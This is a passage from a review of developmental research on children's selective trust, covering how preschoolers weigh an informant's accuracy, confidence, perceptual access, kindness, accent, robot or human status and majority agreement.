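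Confidence also influences whom children trust. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, half of whom saw a confident woman give wrong answers and a hesitant woman give right ones. The confident woman announced "Oh, I know!" and said that whales live in the ground. The other shrugged, said "I guess", and correctly answered that they live in the water. Overall, the children slightly preferred the accurate woman, but this preference was stronger among the older ones. When the women disagreed about unfamiliar animals, the younger half of the group, up to about five years and one month, sided with the confident woman 49 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the older half.

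Poor memory does not explain the difference. When the experimenter asked which woman had been right about the familiar animals, 35 of the 48 children knew, and the 13 who did not were spread fairly evenly across the younger and older halves. So most of the younger children could tell who had been wrong, yet as a group they still followed her about half the time. They may not yet have understood that past accuracy is a better guide than approval, or they may have understood this but found the approval hard to resist.

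Even older children may rely on confidence when informants have been equally accurate. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an earlier experiment in which two witnesses to an accident each made one true and one false statement. One was confident both times, while the other was confident when she was right and hesitant when she was wrong. Adults who could give the task their full attention later believed the second witness, whose confidence had matched her accuracy, but five- and six-year-olds believed the first.

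### When the record changes

In all these experiments, each speaker's record is complete before the children have to rely on it. In ordinary life, a child hears the same few people every day and has to keep revising her opinion of them. Ronfard and Lane, in *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, had 120 children aged four to seven play four rounds of a sticker game. In each round, a woman on film called Tracy looked into two cups and said which one held the sticker. The child chose a cup and then saw what was in both. Tracy was wrong once, in the first, second or third round depending on the child.

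Children began by trusting Tracy. If she was wrong in the first round, most of them chose the other cup in the second. When she had been right once and wrong once, they followed her about half the time, and when she had been right twice and wrong once, they trusted her as much as they had at the start. After two correct answers and no mistakes, they trusted her more than they had at the start. By the last round, the timing of her mistake made no consistent difference.

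These results partly settle what the four-object films left open, at least for children of four and over. If children counted only errors, they would trust Tracy equally after one mistake, however often she had been right. If they looked only at the proportion of errors, they would trust a speaker with two correct answers no more than a stranger. The children did neither, so they must have used both Tracy's successes and her failures.

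A simple estimate shows how this could work. Suppose a child credits any new speaker with one true statement and half a false one, adds whatever she then observes, and works out what share of the total is true. Her estimate starts at 67 per cent and falls to 40 per cent after one error, so the other cup is now more likely to be the right one. One success and one error give 57 per cent, two successes and one error give 67, and two successes alone give 86. The starting values are arbitrary, but the estimates rise and fall as the children's trust did.

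In the earlier calculation for the three-year-olds who never found a sticker, the child began with the equivalent of 50 statements, so seven falsehoods hardly changed her trust. The children in this game behaved as if they had begun with one or two. They were older, which probably explains much of the difference. But Ronfard and Lane had also told them they could choose whichever cup they liked, and the woman was on a screen, which made her easier to go against than someone in the room.

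Half of the children heard Tracy say, "I'm really sorry. I made a mistake." These children were more likely to think she had named the wrong cup by accident, but no more likely to trust her in the next round. Children also rated her as less nice and less smart just after her error, but these ratings did not explain which children followed her next. An apology may indicate something about a speaker's intentions, but it doesn't show that she will be right next time. Ronfard and Lane suggest that an apology that gave a reason, such as that she couldn't see the sticker, might have worked better.

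### How strong the preference is

Sobel and Finiasz, in *How Children Learn From Others*, combined results from 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants, mostly between two and five years old. When the speakers differed only in accuracy or expertise, children chose to ask the better one 67 per cent of the time and accepted her answers equally often. When an experimenter asked them directly who was good at naming things, they answered correctly 78 per cent of the time. An average of 67 per cent, or about 2.7 trials out of four, could mean that a third of the children always chose the better speaker while the rest guessed, or that nearly all of them favoured her slightly.

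Preferences were no stronger in small studies than in large ones. Sobel and Finiasz take this as a sign that the preference is robust, because small studies would tend to show stronger preferences if journals had published only the ones that happened to succeed. However, they included only published articles, and they searched for them in December 2017.

The order of the questions affected children's answers more than how the speakers were presented. Children did about as well with puppets, photographs and films as with people in the room, although few studies with live speakers included a question about whom children would like to consult. Children were more likely to accept the more accurate speaker's answer if the experimenter had first asked them to choose whom to consult, particularly if they were older. A girl who has just said that she would like to ask Ruth may find it awkward to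 reject Ruth's answer. In many of the experiments in this section, the same children chose both whom to ask and whose answer to accept, so part of their preference for the names the accurate speaker gave may come from a wish to be consistent.

The effect of age also depends on what children are asked. Older children were better at choosing whom to ask and at saying who was good at naming, but Sobel and Finiasz found no overall improvement in whose word children accepted. This conflicts with the large gap between three- and four-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' films, and with separate meta-analyses by Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2019), perhaps because Sobel and Finiasz included toddlers and studies with a single speaker. Children under four were near chance when two speakers gave different names for a new object, but above chance when only one speaker named it. The above-chance result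 seems odd, because three-year-olds readily believe a lone deceiver. Scoring may partly explain it, since a child who accepts everything she hears will look selective whenever the lone speaker is accurate.

Results for the youngest children are inconsistent. Krogh-Jespersen and Echols (2012) found that two-year-olds learned new names equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant speakers, whereas Koenig and Woodward (2010) and others found that children were selective by that age.

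Children's preference for the more accurate speaker is weakest when another cue favours her rival. Sobel and Finiasz found that children accepted the more accurate or expert speaker's word 77 per cent of the time when a cue such as familiarity or accent also favoured her, but only 55 per cent of the time when it favoured the other speaker. The 55 per cent figure comes from just 18 groups of children and combines cues as different as a teacher's familiar face, a confident voice and the agreement of several bystanders, some of which are better reasons than others to believe someone.

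## Do children care how a speaker came to know?

A record of right answers does not show how the speaker arrived at them. Ruth could have named the spoon and the shoe correctly because a friend had whispered the words to her, and Clara could have called the spoon a duck because she couldn't see it from her chair. A child who judged them only by their answers would then trust Ruth more than she should and not trust Clara enough.

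Nurmsoo and colleagues compare a child who only counts a speaker's errors to an adult who ignores the chimes of a clock that keeps bad time, without needing to know what is wrong with it. Most experiments on past accuracy would have come out the same way if children treated speakers like this. To find out whether children do more, an experimenter has to vary a speaker's accuracy separately from her perceptual access, meaning what she has seen, felt or heard of the thing she is talking about. A child who takes access into account is judging the basis of a claim, which she couldn't do just by counting errors.

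Infants may already be sensitive to how a speaker came to know something. Nurmsoo and colleagues report that 16-month-olds in Koenig and Echols's study of false naming also looked longer when a speaker correctly named an object she could not see. Wiebe, Granata and Lane (2021), in *Minds and Messages*, describe studies in which young preschoolers typically picked the person who had looked inside a box as the one who knew its contents. Children take a further step when they use this understanding to decide whom to believe.

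### Seeing against feeling

In *Children's ability to infer utterance veracity from speaker informedness* (Robinson, Champion and Mitchell, 1999), children weighed their own view of a hidden object against an adult's. *Gaining Knowledge via Other Minds* (Robinson, Butterfill and Nurmsoo, 2011) reports that three- and four-year-olds in that study were more likely to believe an adult who was well informed than one who was not. In the 2011 paper's own version, children guessed which of three toys was in a box. An adult then either looked inside or said she would just guess, and marked her answer on a strip of photographs. When the photographs were in plain view, three- to four-year-olds adopted her answer 58 per cent of the time if she had looked and 26 per cent if she hadn't. For four- to five-year-olds, the figures were 83 and 25 per cent. But the adult had explained in a practice round that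 she knew the answer because she had looked, so the children may partly have been applying a rule they had just learned.

Robinson and Whitcombe (2003), in *Children's Suggestibility in Relation to Their Understanding about Sources of Knowledge*, gave no such lesson, and their game was harder. A puppet secretly put one of two toys into a cardboard tunnel. Some pairs of toys differed only in colour, such as a red and a blue ladybird, and others only in hardness. One player looked through a window in the side while the other reached in and felt the toy, so who had better information depended on how the two toys differed. The child said which toy it was, the adult always said it was the other one, and the puppet asked the child again.

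The 54 children were between three and a half and five and a half years old. When the children had better access than the adult, the younger class kept their own answer on about 92 per cent of trials and the older class on every trial. When the adult had better access, the children switched to her answer on 83 per cent of trials.

Robinson and Whitcombe also tested whether the children switched only because they felt unsure. A child who has felt a ladybird but not seen it knows she is guessing its colour, and might take anyone's word. They therefore added trials in which neither player could know the answer, for instance because both had only felt a toy that could be identified only by its colour. The children were just as unsure on these trials, but they accepted the adult's answer only 46 per cent of the time. So they must have been comparing what the adult could know with what they could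 know themselves.

The same children also watched films in which two adults, Jack and Anne, investigated a box. One looked, the other felt, and they disagreed about what was inside. The table compares the two games. Guessing would give 50 per cent in every row.

| | Three to four | Four to five |
|---|---|---|
| Playing: believed whoever had the better access | 83% | 96% |
| Playing: correctly said whether they knew from their own senses or from the adult | 58% | 75% |
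| Watching: believed whoever had the better access | 56% | 71% |
| Watching: correctly said whether the person they believed had looked or felt | 82% | 84% |

When they were the players, many of the younger children chose correctly but couldn't say what they had based the choice on. Some believed the adult and then said they knew the answer because they had seen it themselves. Forgetting does not explain this. In a second experiment, some children correctly recalled that the adult had seen a whole picture of a strawberry and that they themselves had seen only a patch of it, but still said they knew it was a strawberry because they saw it.

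As onlookers, the younger children remembered who had looked and who had felt, but did no better than chance at choosing whom to believe. The girl at the table with Ruth and Clara and the children in most conflicting-informants tasks are onlookers too. Robinson and Whitcombe suggest that players can draw on what they have just seen or felt, whereas onlookers have to work out in the abstract what looking or feeling would tell someone else. Children who had played the tunnel game first did somewhat better with the films, which fits this suggestion. The contrast between seeing and feeling is also subtle. Robinson and Whitcombe cite an easier task by Povinelli and deBlois (1992), in which one adult had hidden an object and the other had been out of the room. Four-year-old onlookers did fairly well on it, though three-year-olds still did badly.

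### Asking the person who has looked

In all of these games the adult gives her answer without being asked. Robinson and colleagues found that children were less discerning when they had to ask for it. When the adult had already marked her answer behind a barrier, four- to five-year-olds stood up to look at it on 48 per cent of trials if she had seen inside the box and 9 per cent if she had not. When she would answer only if the child rang her on a toy phone, they rang on 25 per cent of trials if she had looked and 16 per cent if she had not, a difference just short of statistical significance.

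In another of their experiments, one puppet looked in the box and another looked in a pencil case. Seventy per cent of four- to five-year-olds correctly said, on both trials, which puppet knew what was in the box, but only 53 per cent chose to ask that puppet both times. The rates for five- to six-year-olds were similar, at 77 and 50 per cent. All four rates are above chance (25 per cent for getting both trials right), but in an earlier experiment with the same choice, the younger group did not perform above chance.

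This is odd, because four-year-olds are good at asking the speaker who has been more accurate. Robinson and colleagues think that asking makes it harder for children to connect the speaker's answer with her having looked. When a woman looks in a box and immediately says "cat", a child can easily connect the two. But when she says "cat" in reply to the child's question, the question seems to be the cause, and the child may lose track of whether she ever looked. A four-year-old who asks "Where's my coat?" may not consider whether the person saw where it went.

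### Mistakes with an excuse

If children understand why access to information matters, they should be more forgiving of a speaker who was wrong only because she couldn't see. Nurmsoo and Robinson published two papers on this in 2009, with opposite results.

In *Identifying unreliable informants*, Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009) used the usual films of two people naming objects. In the first experiment, one speaker named a cup, a book and a shoe correctly while the other, wearing a scarf as a blindfold, got them all wrong. The experimenter told the children that this speaker could not see, and the rules of the game obliged both speakers to answer. The blindfold then came off, and the two gave different names for a new object. Four- to five-year-olds accepted the accurate speaker's name on 67 per cent of trials, compared with 77 per cent when the other speaker had made the same errors without a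 blindfold. The figures for three- to four-year-olds were 55 and 66 per cent. Both differences are in the direction expected if children made some allowance for the blindfold, but neither was statistically reliable.

Trusting the accurate speaker is still reasonable here, since she has shown that she knows some words and the other has had no chance to. So in the second experiment both speakers misnamed everything, but one was blindfolded and the other could see. An adult would presumably prefer the blindfolded speaker. Children from three to five chose her name for the new object 50 per cent of the time, and six- to seven-year-olds 53 per cent of the time. Yet when asked about the errors, 82 per cent of the oldest group said that she hadn't been able to see. The results were no different in a third experiment, in which both speakers first gave a correct answer with their eyes uncovered.

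The other paper, *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, used the tunnel game with 67 children aged three to six. A monkey puppet misidentified three toys. For some children it had an excuse, such as having felt but not seen the toy when the toys differed only in colour, and for the rest it had none. In the next two rounds, the child guessed a toy's identity and the puppet, which now had the information it needed, contradicted the guess. Of the children who had seen excusable errors, 71 per cent believed the puppet both times, compared with 34 per cent (11 of 32) of those who had seen inexcusable ones.

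Robinson and Nurmsoo (2009), in *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?*, found the same with a different excuse for the speaker's errors. They showed 97 children that a cereal box, a building-block box and a DVD case each contained a toy cat. A puppet then got all three wrong, either because he judged by the outside or, inexplicably, despite having looked inside. He then looked into a crayon box and said it held something other than what the child expected. Fifty-seven per cent of children believed him if his earlier errors were excusable and 20 per cent if they were not.

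Part of that gap might come from what Dexter said. He said "crayons", a likely thing to find in a crayon box, to most of the children in the first group, but he always said "fish" in the second. The gap remains, though, among the children who had expected crayons, all of whom heard "fish". Of these children, 17 of 24 believed the excusable Dexter and 3 of 11 believed the other one, though these numbers are small.

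Children who could explain Dexter's particular mistakes, for example by saying that the box had cornflakes on the front, were more likely to believe him afterwards (75 per cent against 41). Their scores on a standard false-belief test were not related to whether they believed him. *Young children's treating of utterances as unreliable sources of knowledge* (Robinson, Mitchell and Nye, 1995) found that three- and four-year-olds sometimes disbelieved an adult about the surprising contents of a box even though they had watched the adult look inside.

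It isn't clear why children excuse the errors of a puppet in a tunnel game but not those of a blindfolded woman. One possibility is that onlookers find this kind of reasoning harder than players do, as in Robinson and Whitcombe's films. But four- to five-year-olds beat chance with those films, so watching alone should not prevent seven-year-olds from succeeding. Nurmsoo and Robinson also suggest that children are more cautious about words, because a wrong word will mislead them for longer than a wrong guess about a toy in a tunnel. That would explain why they avoid anyone who has made errors, but when both speakers have made them, a cautious child still has reason to prefer the one with an excuse. Finally, they suggest that the films are socially strange. Nobody on screen reacts when a grown woman calls a ball a mug, and children who watch people behave so mechanically may judge them as they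 would judge a machine. If that is right, the standard task underestimates how much children consider the reasons for a speaker's errors. Nurmsoo and Robinson proposed testing names and hidden toys with the same procedure to separate these explanations.

### Right answers with help

Einav and Robinson (2011), in *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, tested children with two informants who were equally accurate, only one of whom was knowledgeable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough*, two puppets named every animal correctly, but one always relied on help from a character called Ted. The experimenter then took Ted away and showed the child a picture of a mongoose. Four- and five-year-olds tended to ask the puppet that had not needed help what the animal was, while three-year-olds asked either. In a second study, four-year-olds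 also trusted the unaided puppet's answers more.

Both puppets answered correctly, so a child who only counted right answers would have had no reason to prefer one. The four-year-olds may simply have noticed that the helped puppet seemed ignorant, since even three-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiment avoided a speaker who said she didn't know. But in that case the three-year-olds in this study should have avoided the helped puppet too, and they seem to have been satisfied with a correct final answer.

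Younger children also have more trouble when a speaker claims knowledge she can't have. In *Older but not younger preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims*, preschoolers heard people say that they knew where something was. Both age groups accepted the claim when the speaker had seen the relevant event. Only the older group reliably rejected it when the speaker had not, although many younger children also rejected it and gave good reasons.

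Children may also have to choose between someone who has seen the answer and someone who has been more accurate in the past. Brosseau-Liard and Birch (2011), in *Epistemic States and Traits*, found that five-year-olds who wanted to know what was in a box chose the person who had looked inside over the person with the better record. This is the right choice, because being good at naming objects doesn't help someone know what is in a closed box. For the name of an unfamiliar toy in full view, the record would be the better guide.

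The age at which children start to care how a speaker knows depends on the judgement they have to make. The evidence is firm that three- and four-year-olds care when someone who has seen more than they have contradicts their guess. From about four, they also distinguish a speaker's own knowledge from answers borrowed from someone else, though only one pair of studies supports this. The evidence conflicts on whether four- and five-year-olds ask the right person, and even seven-year-olds fail when the speakers are blindfolded. *Savvy or Haphazard?* compared how 176 children aged three to six used past accuracy, confidence and visual access, and found that how well a child did on one task was mostly uncorrelated with how well they did on the others.

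### One person who knows against several who don't

When several people agree, a child has to consider how they know. Einav (2014), in *Does the Majority Always Know Best?*, had 103 children aged four to six hear a majority and a lone dissenter disagree about what hidden drawings showed. Five- and six-year-olds sided with the majority when an absent third person had drawn the pictures, but consistently believed the dissenter when he had drawn them himself. Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, report that children under five sided with the majority even when the dissenter had drawn the pictures.

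Kim and Spelke suspected that four-year-olds could do better if the majority's lack of evidence was more obvious. They used cartoon circles with faces, so that children would have little social reason to join either side. In one condition, a lone circle and a circle with two friends both looked into a box. The one with friends whispered to them, and then all three named one object while the loner named another. Four-year-olds tended to side with the three. They showed no preference when the circle with friends gave her answer three times and her friends said nothing, so repetition alone did not persuade them.

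Only one member of the trio had looked, so the group had no more direct evidence than the loner. But her friends' agreement might show that they considered her a reliable witness. Kim and Spelke cite research in which adults also trusted one person's observation more when others endorsed it.

In the last experiment, the circle with friends did not look in the box. While her friends were away, she said she would pretend to know what was inside and tell them her pretend answer. The friends came back, heard her whisper the answer and repeated it. This time, four-year-olds sided with the loner, who had looked (p = .003).

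Each condition had only 16 children, but the reversal was large. It came from two changes at once, since the circle did not look and also said that she was pretending. Four-year-olds might not have discounted the group if she had not looked but said nothing about it. Einav's five- and six-year-olds heard no such announcement and had to work out for themselves that the person who drew a picture knows what it shows.

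## Whom do children believe when the kind or popular speaker is wrong?

In most experiments on past accuracy, the two speakers are equally pleasant. The girl's choice is harder with Clara, who smiles at her while calling a spoon a duck, because the smile gives the girl a reason to side with Clara that has nothing to do with whether Clara is right. Researchers have tested how children weigh several such reasons against knowledge, including kindness, fame, a familiar accent and the approval of onlookers. Whether children follow the more knowledgeable speaker depends a lot on how easily they can tell who knows more.

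### Kindness against expertise

*When do children trust the expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013) reports three experiments with preschoolers. In the first, which Jarrett (2013) describes in *Young children trust kindness over expertise*, 48 children aged three to five met male twins, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles. The twins gave different names for obscure objects, and the children had to say which name was right. Three-year-olds struggled to favour the twin with the relevant expertise, and four- and five-year-olds favoured him only modestly.

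In the second experiment, one twin acted nice and the other nasty, using posture, facial expression and tone of voice. The eagle expert was the nice one for some children and the nasty one for others. Children believed the nice twin 70 per cent of the time, and they preferred the relevant expert only if he was also nice.

The children might have assumed that a nice man who knows about bicycles also knows a bit about birds. So in the third experiment, one man was an expert and the experimenters explicitly said the other had no relevant expertise. Children still chose the nice man's answers 62 per cent of the time when he lacked expertise, and 65 per cent when he was the expert, so his expertise made little difference.

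In all three experiments, children seemed to find it harder to choose the relevant expert's answer than to judge him knowledgeable. Some may have known who the expert was and still chosen the other man's answer. But niceness affected their judgements of knowledge too, since in the third experiment they also tended to think the nice non-expert knew the answers.

Lane, Wellman and Gelman (2012), in *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony*, found a similar effect with 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults. Both groups preferred to ask and believe people who were nice, smart and honest. In tasks where they also had to consider whether a person had seen the relevant information, children under five said that people with good traits knew things they'd had no chance to find out. For example, a child might say that Clara knows what is in a closed box because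 she is nice. Even young preschoolers can usually pick the person who has looked, so a pleasant character seems to interfere with this ability.

Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015), in *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, came closest to the case of Ruth and Clara. They tested 187 children aged three to five with one informant who was competent but mean and another who was incompetent but nice. In the first two experiments, children learned about competence from the informants' past behavior, and then accepted new names from the two equally often.

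In the third experiment, the experimenters described the competent informant as smart, someone who gives right answers and knows what things are called, and described the other as the opposite. Children then sided with the competent informant, even though she was mean. Johnston told the Yale Daily News that the earlier results had surprised the team. She thinks children find it hard to infer from a few correct names that someone is smart, and that niceness distracts them while they try. It fits this explanation that individual children's choices were related to how well they could evaluate competence, but not to how well they could evaluate benevolence.

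Besides saving the children an inference, the descriptions may have prompted their answers. An experimenter who says that one woman gives right answers and the other doesn't has nearly told the child which name to choose, and the child has good reason to trust the experimenter. So the third experiment shows that niceness does not stop children from acting on a clear statement about who is reliable. It is weaker evidence that they could resist a nice but unreliable speaker on their own.

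### Avoiding the nasty speaker

The nice speaker's rival in these experiments was usually unpleasant, so the children may have been avoiding him more than they were drawn to the nice one. A choice between two people can't separate these explanations. Corriveau, Meints and Harris addressed the same problem in research on accuracy by adding a neutral speaker, but few studies of kindness include a speaker who is less warm without being unpleasant. Similarly, Hermes and colleagues (2018) report that children sometimes favour a competent person even for tasks outside her area of competence, but this seems to happen only when they are avoiding someone incompetent.

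Avoiding a nasty speaker can be sensible. In the model that Oktar and colleagues applied to adults, advice is a poorer guide when the speaker cares little about the listener. A nasty eagle expert knows the right name but might give a wrong one out of spite. On this view, children who reject the mean expert are weighing his goodwill against his knowledge. Even the three-year-olds in Mascaro and Sperber's first study preferred a benevolent communicator to a malevolent one.

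But distrusting one speaker's motives is no reason to think that a kinder speaker knows more, and the preschoolers in Landrum and colleagues' study credited the kind non-expert with knowledge. Children under five in Lane and colleagues' study made a similar mistake. Croce and Boseovski (2020) conclude from a review of this work, *Trait or testimony*, that children apply what they know about a speaker's benevolence or malevolence too broadly. So children probably prefer kind speakers partly because they are wary of mean ones and partly because they mistakenly believe that nice people know more.

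Ruth is less charming than Clara, but she isn't mean to the girl. If children mostly avoid nastiness, Clara's smiles would give her little advantage over Ruth, and the experiments with mean experts would overstate how easily children are charmed. Testing this would require pairing an inaccurate, warm speaker with an accurate speaker who is neither warm nor cold.

### What the averages show

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined results from 51 studies, containing 88 experiments with three- to six-year-olds, in three meta-analyses. In the first, the speakers differed in knowledge, and children favoured the more knowledgeable one. In the second, the speakers differed in social characteristics, and children favoured the one with positive characteristics. Both effects were medium to large. In the third, the speakers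 differed in both ways. Three-year-olds showed no preference for a more knowledgeable speaker with negative social characteristics over a less knowledgeable one with positive characteristics, but four- to six-year-olds consistently preferred the more knowledgeable speaker.

*Children's Selective Trust*, an earlier review by Tong, Wang and Li (2019), reports effect sizes for children's trust in previously accurate informants. The effect size d here measures how far children's scores were from chance, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When children chose whom to ask, the median was 0.60 for three-year-olds and 0.80 for four-year-olds. When they chose whose answer to accept, the medians were 0.61 and 0.96. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.61 would mean that about 73 per cent of children scored above chance, and 0.96 would mean about 83 per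 cent.

When the speakers also had social characteristics that interfered with the choice, the medians in the 2019 review were −0.03 for asking and −0.17 for accepting an answer, so the preference for the accurate speaker disappeared. These medians don't necessarily contradict the finding that four- to six-year-olds put knowledge first. A median can be close to zero if younger children lean towards the pleasant speaker and older ones towards the accurate speaker, and it gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

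It is harder to explain why the preschoolers in Landrum and colleagues' experiments, many of whom were four or five, so often followed the nice man. One reason is that expertise was a weak cue. To use it, a child had to work out which objects an eagle expert would know about, and even the older children were only modestly good at this when both men were equally pleasant. Open nastiness is also a stronger social cue than, for example, an unfamiliar face. Children can favour knowledge on average across many pairs of cues even if they favour kindness in some of them.

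A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the cue could matter. If each cue multiplies the odds that a child believes a speaker, the results of Landrum and colleagues' third experiment (62 and 65 per cent) imply that niceness multiplied the odds by about 1.74 and expertise by only 1.07. When one of Pasquini and colleagues' speakers was always right and the other always wrong, three-year-olds accepted the name given by the accurate woman 67 per cent of the time (odds of about 2) and four-year-olds 88 per cent (odds of about 7.3). If the inaccurate woman had also been the nice one, these odds would be divided by 1.74, and three-year-olds would side with the accurate woman 54 per cent of the time and four-year-olds 81 per cent.

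This is close to the pattern in the third meta-analysis. Niceness need not become less appealing as children get older; they may just get better at using accuracy. However, the calculation combines experiments from different laboratories, and it predicts more trust in the accurate speaker than Johnston and colleagues found in their first two experiments, where children aged three to five showed no preference. That result would make sense if niceness competes with accuracy and also makes it harder to notice, as Johnston suggests.

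### Famous characters and foreign accents

The same change with age appears when the less reliable speaker is popular. The University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* describes an experiment in which 120 children saw uncommon fruits on a screen. A popular cartoon character, such as Mickey Mouse or a "Paw Patrol" dog, made one claim about each fruit, and a woman identified as a fruit expert made another. Three-year-olds believed the character, while four- and five-year-olds believed the woman if they were convinced she knew more.

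Accent is a subtler cue. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris had two bilingual women each record the same clips in English, once with an American accent and once with a Spanish one, so that a preference for one accent could not come from a particular woman's looks or voice. The 61 American children first heard both women read from a storybook, then chose between them when the women named new objects. Next, one woman named four familiar objects correctly while the other got them all wrong, and the children chose between them again for more new objects. The table shows how often the children chose the woman with the American accent, counting both whom they asked and whose name they accepted. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

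| | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either woman had named familiar objects | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| After the woman with the American accent was right | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| After the woman with the American accent was wrong | 49% | 30% | 25% |

Four- and five-year-olds switched away from the woman who sounded like them once she had made mistakes. Three-year-olds ended up with no preference, and neither of their changes was statistically reliable. The last two rows come from groups of only nine to twelve children. But a second experiment with 72 four-year-olds supports the result for that age, because a foreign accent did not make them less likely to choose the accurate speaker. When one woman was always right and the other always wrong, children chose the accurate one 78 per cent of the time if only she had a foreign accent and 77 per cent if both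 women had American accents. When one woman was right three times out of four and the other once, the figures were 64 and 63 per cent.

Children have some reason to prefer a native speaker for the names of things, because she probably knows more English words. But Corriveau and colleagues point out that in an earlier study children also preferred native speakers' silent demonstrations of how to use new objects, where knowing English should not have helped. Children also excused the native speaker's errors. Most in each age group said that she was "just pretending" and not that she didn't know the names, whereas most said that the foreign speaker didn't know. Four- and five-year-olds still stopped following the native speaker, perhaps because someone who pretends about the name of a spoon might also pretend about the name of a new toy.

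In the first experiment, seven children at one point accepted the wrong name for a familiar object, always from the woman with the American accent. All seven gave the right name when the experimenter asked what the object really was, so they had probably not believed the woman.

Even at four and five, children don't always prefer the person who has been more accurate. Jaffer and Ma (2015), in *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants*, found that children of these ages preferred to learn new activities and facts from a person who was neither disabled nor obese. When that person had been unreliable and the disabled or obese person had been reliable, the children showed no significant preference for either, so a good record offset the bias but didn't reverse it.

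### Robots

Robots lack many of a person's social advantages, so researchers can use them to test whether children will trust an accurate informant over a human who gets things wrong. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), preschoolers chose between informants who communicated without words. Three-year-olds noticed which was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, even though it showed few signs of acting for itself.

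Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 children in Singapore aged three to five. Each child had one informant, so none had to choose between a robot and a human. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. Older children also treated inaccurate robots and humans alike, but younger ones trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate human. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found something similar with 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was about four. The children trusted robots and voice assistants according to how accurate they had been, but trusted humans in general, even those who had made errors.

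Young children can lose trust in an informant that makes errors, and they do so more quickly when it is a machine. Heyman and colleagues' three-year-olds showed a similar difference between the wolf and a mechanical cue. Loyalty to humans might explain this, but so might experience, since children have heard far more true statements from people than from robots. If so, children would trust humans partly because people have been accurate in the past. The same is true to some extent of a familiar teacher or a native accent, so these "social" cues are not entirely separate from cues about knowledge.

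### Onlookers who nod

Bystanders' approval can also influence whom children believe. In Fusaro and Harris's *Children assess informant reliability using bystanders' non-verbal cues* (2008), four-year-olds watched two adults give different names for an unfamiliar object. Two bystanders nodded and smiled at one adult's names, and shook their heads and frowned at the other's. Most of the children accepted the names the bystanders had approved.

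The bystanders then left, and the two adults named more new objects. Children with a more advanced understanding of mental states continued to favour the adult the bystanders had approved of. These children may have taken the nods as a sign that she knew what things were called, which would be a reason to believe her later too. The others may have taken each nod to mean only that the name just given was right, which would give them no reason to trust her next one.

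Either use of the nods is reasonable, because agreement is some evidence of truth, as Kim and Spelke point out, and the children in this experiment had no other evidence about who was right. The bystanders also smiled as they nodded, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their agreement from the effect of their warmth. A later paper, *Going with the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009), found that preschoolers side with a majority about the name of a new object, and afterwards prefer to learn from a member of that majority over a dissenter.

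Children give less weight to approval when they have other evidence. According to Hermes and colleagues, Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015) found that older preschoolers trusted a reliable dissenter over an unreliable majority. In a study by Fusaro (2006), three- and four-year-olds heard implausible claims, such as that fish live in trees. Most of the children did not believe them, but 37 per cent accepted such a claim if a bystander approved of it. Some of these children may have been persuaded, and others may have gone along with the adults. An experimenter can tell which only by giving them a second way to answer.

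### A majority that is plainly wrong

Corriveau and Harris (2010), in *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which adults judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group unanimously give the wrong answer. The adults went along with the group about a third of the time. In Corriveau and Harris's version, three- and four-year-olds first picked out the longest of three lines by themselves, and always got it right. They then saw films of three women who all pointed to a line 10 or 20 per cent shorter than the longest. After each film, the experimenter reminded the child which line the women had chosen and asked which one the child thought was big.

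In the first experiment, with 40 children, three-year-olds gave the women's wrong answer on 21 per cent of trials and four-year-olds on 19 per cent. In the second, with another 40, the rates were 29 and 23 per cent. Every wrong answer matched the women's choice rather than the third line, so the children were not simply confused. They deferred less as the trials went on, although nobody had told them whether they were right.

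The second experiment added a practical task after each film. A toy rabbit stood on one side of a gap, with the child's favourite sticker on the other. The experimenter showed the child the three strips from the film and asked which one was the big one that would help make a bridge. Only the longest strip would reach. All 40 children chose it on all four trials, including the 22 who had just given the women's answer at least once.

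The children did not try out their bridges until the end, so they could not have learned from losing stickers that the women were wrong. But the second task differed from the first in that the children chose between real strips instead of lines on a screen, could see the gap, and were answering a similar question for the second time, which sometimes leads children to change their answers. If repetition alone had made them switch, some of those who had been right the first time should have switched to a wrong strip, but none did.

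Asian American children deferred more than white American children, though the difference was significant only when Corriveau and Harris combined both experiments. The paper's discussion gives the rates as 40 and 18 per cent of trials, but the rates calculated from its counts of how often children deferred are about 31 and 18 per cent. Both groups made no errors on the bridge task, so they differed in what they were willing to say about the lines rather than in what they could see. Corriveau and Harris call the children's behaviour "respectful deference", and suggest that differences in how parents teach courtesy and compliance may explain why some children show more of it.

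Children might defer to adults for fear of getting into trouble, so Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, used other children as the majority. They put four German four-year-olds from the same kindergarten in small booths, each with a picture book. One page showed a family of cartoon animals in three sizes, called Daddy, Mummy and Baby, and the opposite page showed a copy of one of them. The children took turns saying which one it was. They thought their books were the same, but on some pages one child's book showed a different animal. That child always answered last, after hearing the other three give an answer that was wrong for the picture in front of her.

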